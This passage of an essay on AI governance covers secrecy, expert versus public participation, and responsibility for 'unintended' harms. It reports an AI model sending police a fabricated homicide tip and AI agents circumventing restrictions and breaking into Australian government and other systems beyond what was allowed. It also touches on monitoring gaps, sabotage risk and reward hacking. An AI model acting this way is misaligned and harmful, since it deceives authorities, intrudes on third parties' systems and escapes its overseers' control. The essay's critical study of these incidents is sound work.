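The questions about evidence, oversight and how disagreements are settled therefore have no public answer. The government has a reason to hide the evidence, since a detailed hacking test could help hackers. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, because an attacker would learn nothing useful from the name of a review board or the steps by which a developer can dispute a decision.

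Even companies briefed on the White House's AI framework do not know exactly which models it covers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed-source models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Smaller developers worry that the process will entrench big companies' closed models as "government-approved". Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes fears that firms outside the briefings will not volunteer their models because they know too little about the review.

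CAISI, which tests models before release, had given the public another source of evidence by publishing reports on what the models can do. Officials have told it to pause those reports while the government carries out Trump's order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The EU, by contrast, publishes the criteria by which it sorts AI systems into risk tiers, as the law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Classifying the criteria is therefore a choice, though the EU's tiers cover much more than hacking, and publishing them would reveal less to an attacker.

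### The case for leaving it to experts

Some dangers show up only in technical tests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could work out how to exploit them. People who used the model to draft letters would never have noticed this ability. Expertise can also be a check on companies, because a regulator without its own experts has to rely on what the developer tells it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found large gaps between what governments wanted to do about AI and the technical tools they had to do it.

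Secrecy also has a serious justification, because a published test helps attackers and lets developers train a model to pass it without making the model any safer. The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the case for secrecy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* accepts that the United States had good reasons to guard some nuclear secrets. But the system grew until it blocked legitimate research, and officials used it to silence critics. Secrecy could also reveal information. When American physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission, their Soviet colleagues noticed the gap in the journals, concluded that a bomb was a grave possibility and pressed Moscow to act.

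Lay panels can be slow. The same article describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms. The mayor called a public hearing in June 1976, a local review board met twice a week through the autumn, and the city council passed an ordinance in February 1977. Eight months is far too long for a review that has to finish within 30 days, but the Cambridge board was writing rules for future experiments, not ruling on a single experiment against a deadline. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently did not drive the research away.

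*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar division of labour for AI. It argues that assemblies are a poor choice for diagnosing a technical incident but could help set the limits of emergency action in advance. This division largely answers the objection about speed, but it requires someone to decide which questions are technical, and STS scholars disagree about who that should be.

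### Collins and Evans against Jasanoff

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that STS had made a good case for letting more people into technical decisions but had given no reason to limit how many. They called this the problem of extension. They proposed that people should take part in a technical judgement to the extent that they have relevant expertise, with or without formal qualifications.

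Collins and Evans's main example was the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, whose land received radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The farmers understood the local grazing better than the government's scientists, who largely ignored them. Collins and Evans argued that the farmers belonged in the technical discussion because of what they knew. They would have excluded a Londoner who merely disliked nuclear power from that discussion, while giving the Londoner the same say as anyone else in whether Britain should use it. By the same standard, a nurse who works with a diagnostic AI system every day could help evaluate it, but a randomly chosen voter would not be qualified to score a test of an AI system's hacking ability.

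In her reply, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Jasanoff argued that institutions decide which questions are technical and which expertise is relevant, and that these decisions vary between political cultures. A rule that admits only the relevant experts therefore comes too late, because somebody has already framed the problem. She saw public participation as a way to challenge that framing and hold experts to account, as well as to contribute knowledge.

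The US framework supports Jasanoff's argument about framing. Before any expert wrote a benchmark, the president had decided to test for hacking and not, for example, for effects on employment. Once someone has settled the frame, though, Collins and Evans offer the more usable rule, because Jasanoff gives no comparable guidance on when a citizen who disagrees with a test result should defer to the people who ran the test.

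Goñi makes the opposite criticism of Jasanoff, that she gives citizens too small a part. In *The Ethics of Invention*, Jasanoff defends citizens' knowledge mostly as evidence that experts lack. Factory workers, for example, may understand the risks of their workplace better than the engineers who designed it (p. 50). She also writes that experts miss what people can see from "less elevated points of view" (p. 99), a phrase that Goñi thinks keeps the citizen in an inferior position. But people also take part in public life to protest, make demands and refuse, and someone who tells the authorities to take safety seriously is making a demand rather than supplying evidence. The objection is fair to those passages but less fair to Jasanoff's work as a whole. Goñi acknowledges that Jasanoff wants citizens heard on values such as continuity and social justice (p. 58), and Jasanoff's reply to Collins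 and Evans gives the public the job of challenging experts.

### Trials of public participation

Belgium held a citizen panel on AI in 2024, while it had the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgians met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April. They heard from experts, saw demonstrations of 15 kinds of AI application and produced nine key messages. Petit and Oleart attended all three sessions for their paper *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), though they could follow only the French-speaking working groups.

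The panel came too late to affect the AI Act, because negotiators had reached a deal on it in December 2023. The organisers wanted broad "visions" to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for the next five years, and they asked how AI should develop, which excluded the question of whether it should. Most of the experts dwelt on its benefits. The results were largely in line with existing EU policy, and Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing", a show of consultation that lends support to decisions already made. As they partly concede, this agreement is weak evidence that the panel was steered, since well-informed citizens might simply have liked the policy. The timing and the choice of questions are better evidence, and it is hard to identify any decision that the panel changed.

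They also observed a European Commission panel on virtual worlds, which shows how badly informed participants can remain. In the third and last session, a participant still had to ask for a definition of the metaverse. The organisers deserve much of the blame. They put off participants' questions until the end of the first session, then paired the experts' answers with comic ones from an improvisational theatre group.

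In a 2023 trial, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for an AI system and to suggest their own. Anthropic then trained a version of its Claude model on the results. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this version was less biased than the standard one in some areas. Stilgoe points out that companies that run such exercises are interested in how to design their systems, not in how governments should regulate them. The participants' role was close to the limited one that Goñi criticizes, because they told Anthropic what they valued and Anthropic decided what to do with the information.

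The experiment also did not change who writes the rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, again written by a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore, a political theorist, advised a similar OpenAI programme that funded 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants. She says the programme fell far short of the scale that the company's reach could support. She wants Anthropic to open the next revision of the constitution to the public.

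## "Unintended consequences" and responsibility for AI harms

Developers who disclose that an AI system has misbehaved tend to call its behaviour unintended, and they are probably telling the truth. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its Claude models did on real websites during tests. In September 2026 the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Neither company wanted these incidents. According to the third belief Jasanoff criticizes, that lack of intent would also excuse a lack of forethought.

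### Unintended, unforeseen and unforeseeable

A harm is unintended if nobody aimed at it, unforeseen if the people responsible did not think of it, and unforeseeable if they could not have thought of it even with reasonable effort. A dentist knows that an injection will hurt, so the pain is unintended but foreseen. A driver who reads a text message and hits a cyclist may not have thought about cyclists, though any driver could have. The chemists who introduced the refrigerants that later thinned the ozone layer had little chance of predicting the damage.

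Only the chemists have an excuse. The dentist needs a justification, such as the patient's consent, and the driver is negligent. Even the chemists' excuse removes only blame, because a company may still owe compensation for harm it could not have foreseen.

Almost any accident is unforeseeable if one describes it in enough detail. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and the explosion burned one of them badly. Nobody would have predicted an explosion, but the House of Lords still found the Post Office liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play. On this approach, a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen.

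The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences, and later writers mostly replaced his word with "unintended". In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue that the change hid important harms that people anticipated before going ahead anyway. They take from Merton three obstacles to foresight: ignorance, error, and the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any other. Ignorance can be blameless if the knowledge did not exist, but the "immediacy of interest" is hardly an excuse.

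Parvin and Pollock illustrate the problem with a conversation assembled from several real ones. An enthusiast for "smart cities" admires a control centre that could clear traffic for ambulances. A feminist scholar brings up mass surveillance, the risk that hackers could disrupt a whole city at once, and the long wait patients would still face at the hospital. "Sure," he says. "There are always unintended consequences." But she has just described these consequences to him, so he can no longer say that nobody foresaw them.

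He also points out that hospitals have a separate budget. This division of labour is sensible if somebody else has the job of considering traffic and hospitals together, but in the story nobody does. Because the story is a composite, it cannot show how often people use the phrase this way.

### Mystery as an excuse

AI developers have an excuse that traffic engineers lack, because often nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) find that people present deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, as magical and beyond present science, yet accurate enough to reveal a person's identity, emotions and character. People can then cite the accuracy to justify using these systems on others, and the makers can cite the mystery to avoid blame when something goes wrong. Campolo and Crawford summarise this defence as "how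 could we have known?" and call the result "power without responsibility".

One of Parvin and Pollock's main examples is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University used photographs from a dating site to predict sexual orientation. Their model scored 81 percent on men's faces and 71 percent on women's, compared with 61 and 54 percent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski could not say how the model did it, but suggested a disputed theory about prenatal hormones as a possible explanation. They foresaw the danger to gay people and argued that the public needed a warning about what such software could do. The example therefore fits Parvin and Pollock's point about anticipated harms better than "how could we have known?"

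Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, describe claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. This claim about motive is harder to prove than a claim about effect. In any case, people can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and they knew long before then that it could cause stomach bleeding. Campolo and Crawford themselves describe how tiny changes to a picture of a panda made an image-recognition system label it a gibbon with high confidence. Once researchers had published such results, a carmaker could hardly claim that its system's misreading of a stop sign was unforeseeable.

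### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder and included a Philadelphia police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

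According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, enter personal details, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. Whoever wrote those rules evidently expected that a model working on live websites might do damage. Although an invented murder witness is surprising, a false statement in a form is much less so, because the task was to make up things to do on pages that often contain forms. The harm was therefore foreseeable by the standard of the manhole case.

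Anthropic says that most of the other actions in its report were cases of Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping. It had known about this kind of behaviour for months. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April, lists "restriction circumvention" in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. That is rare, but developers run their models many times. If a misstep has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a hypothetical rate of one in a million and 10 million runs, the chance is about 99.995 percent. A developer working on that scale should expect some runs to go wrong, even though it cannot know which ones.

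Anthropic's monitoring did not catch the false tip at the time. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its test logs on September 28, after 72 days. Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

Anthropic contacted the police on October 7, nine days after it found the tip, according to the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It published its report two days later, and says it also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic describes the impact of all these cases as "minimal". That is fair for a tip that nobody read, but it went unread because it landed in the police website's spam folder,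 not because of anything Anthropic did. Anthropic had also picked the webpages at random, so the people who ran them presumably had no chance to refuse to take part in a test.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is more serious because the agent entered a government system without authorisation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On June 18, US time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

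The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI builds those safeguards because it expects models without them might do harm, so it had reason to foresee trouble when it gave this one access to the internet. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and calls it "a new kind of cyber incident". Unauthorised access to a government server was already a known kind of harm, although this kind of intruder was new.

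OpenAI evidently had no monitoring that stopped the agent or raised an alarm in time. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12, while reviewing "billions" of past runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the review followed a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell Services Australia. It says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

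The warning went by email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later during a daily check. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about it on September 24. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

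| | False police tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the action | July 18 | June 18 |
| Company found it | September 28 | By August 12 |
| Company told the agency | October 7 | September 10 |
| Days from action to notice | 81 | 84 |
| Public learned of it | October 9 | September 24 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of what had happened, and neither relied on the claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Jasanoff's third belief therefore fits poorly with what the companies said afterwards. It fits better with how they had organised the work, since each gave a model access to other people's websites without monitoring that could catch a serious mistake promptly.

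### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff's technologies of humility are meant for the period before an accident, when people can still change a project. She first set them out in a 2003 essay under four headings: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. In *We need technologies of humility*, she tells people to ask whether there is another way to evaluate the need a technology addresses, who is most likely to be hurt, who will win and lose, and how to learn more about it. She argues that in ordinary risk analysis, people almost always accept a new technology without asking why anybody needs it.

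Framing matters in the Medicare case because the official review started from the break-in. Albanese's taskforce had to determine whether existing processes could deal with "AI-related cyber incidents", and to consider legislation and law enforcement. Under a broader framing, it would also ask why OpenAI needed to run an agent without the usual safeguards on the live internet, when it might have used copies of public websites. Copies would have made the test less realistic, and OpenAI might have had a good answer, but no Australian was in a position to ask for one.

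The people most exposed were those who depend on Services Australia and cannot take their records elsewhere. As far as anyone knows, the agent did not reach those records. A smaller public body might have been in more danger, because Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock and still took more than a day to notice OpenAI's email. Vulnerability is the hardest of the four headings to apply in advance here, because before the test more or less anyone with a website could have been hurt. Planners of a pesticide plant like the one in Bhopal can find out who lives next door, whereas OpenAI's agent went from one website to another by itself, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI models reached four Australian government systems in all.

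The distribution of costs and benefits is easier to judge. OpenAI stood to gain a better model, while Australian taxpayers paid for a forensic investigation, a taskforce and a review. OpenAI has since offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences, which would offset some of the cost. Australians may also benefit from better AI, but nobody asked them whether they would accept the exchange.

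Much of what was learned about the breach came through the Australian parliament. Its members obtained the emails because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and the government referred the breach to a parliamentary committee on AI. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would send its chief strategy officer to appear before the committee. The documents also showed that officials were worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. If OpenAI had reviewed the breach internally, it would have had no reason to examine the government's conduct, and the government might have preferred not to examine its own.

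### Who watches, and who pays

Jasanoff discussed foresight with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg, also of Harvard, in the university's 2024 podcast *Is AI friend or foe?* Wattenberg compared AI to the steam engine. People worried that early engines would explode, and some did, but he thought later harms of industrialisation, such as nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer, would have been very hard to anticipate. He proposed "very close observation" as a response to this difficulty.

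Jasanoff welcomed this and asked who would be responsible for the monitoring. She said societies chronically fail to invest in it because "brakes are not as exciting as accelerators". Wattenberg replied that a safe driver also needs a clear view and a dashboard. They largely agree about what should happen, but Jasanoff doubts that anyone will pay for it without a disaster. Her example was nuclear waste, which people took seriously only after severe contamination around weapons plants.

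Events in 2026 partly support her doubt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left the connection live. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic evidently had the means to search, and it searched most extensively after things had gone wrong. The records already existed, so what Wattenberg calls observation depends on somebody reading them.

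Jasanoff also complained in the podcast that people link AI with extinction but give "very little specificity about the pathways". She asked whether they meant that AI would seize nuclear arsenals or that it would displace people's capacity to think. Developers have become more specific since then. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) focuses on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. By 2026 the company was publishing risk reports every three to six months. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic looks for concrete examples of abstract threats, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change.

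These documents describe the early steps of a pathway in terms that testers can measure. The later steps, from a hidden code change to a catastrophe, are still supported by argument rather than measurement. The definition of sabotage would cover a model that seized weapons, but not a population that gradually stopped thinking for itself. The gradual disempowerment scenarios come closer to that second danger and describe a pathway to it through the economy, culture and the state.

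### "Unintended" as a technical term

AI safety researchers can reply that Jasanoff mistakes their vocabulary for an excuse. In their field, "unintended" describes behaviour that nobody specified, and they use the word to mark a problem they want to solve. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. This definition does not excuse designers, because it includes poor design as a possible cause.

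The reply rebuts the charge that the field considers forethought impossible or unnecessary. More than a year before the false tip, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two Claude models reported tests for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, and for many other kinds of misaligned behaviour. The purpose of such research is to anticipate these failures.

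But good forecasts make the developer more responsible. Once a company has measured how often its models work around restrictions, it can no longer call the next case unforeseeable. The phrase "unintended model actions" also draws attention to the model and away from the people who decided to use live websites, wrote the instructions and chose how closely to monitor it. Research into a model's behaviour does not settle whether those decisions were reasonable or how soon the police should have been told.

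The technical meaning also leaves out harms caused by systems that work exactly as specified. The traffic centre in Parvin and Pollock's story could guide every ambulance perfectly and still put a whole city under surveillance. A test for unspecified behaviour would not detect this harm, because it would result from the system working as specified.

Safety researchers have reason to worry about how critics use their findings. If every published forecast becomes evidence of negligence, companies will be tempted to look less closely or publish less. American aviation deals with a similar problem by rewarding prompt reports. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to a NASA-run system within ten days, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A comparable deadline for AI developers would have given OpenAI a reason to contact Services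 Australia in August.
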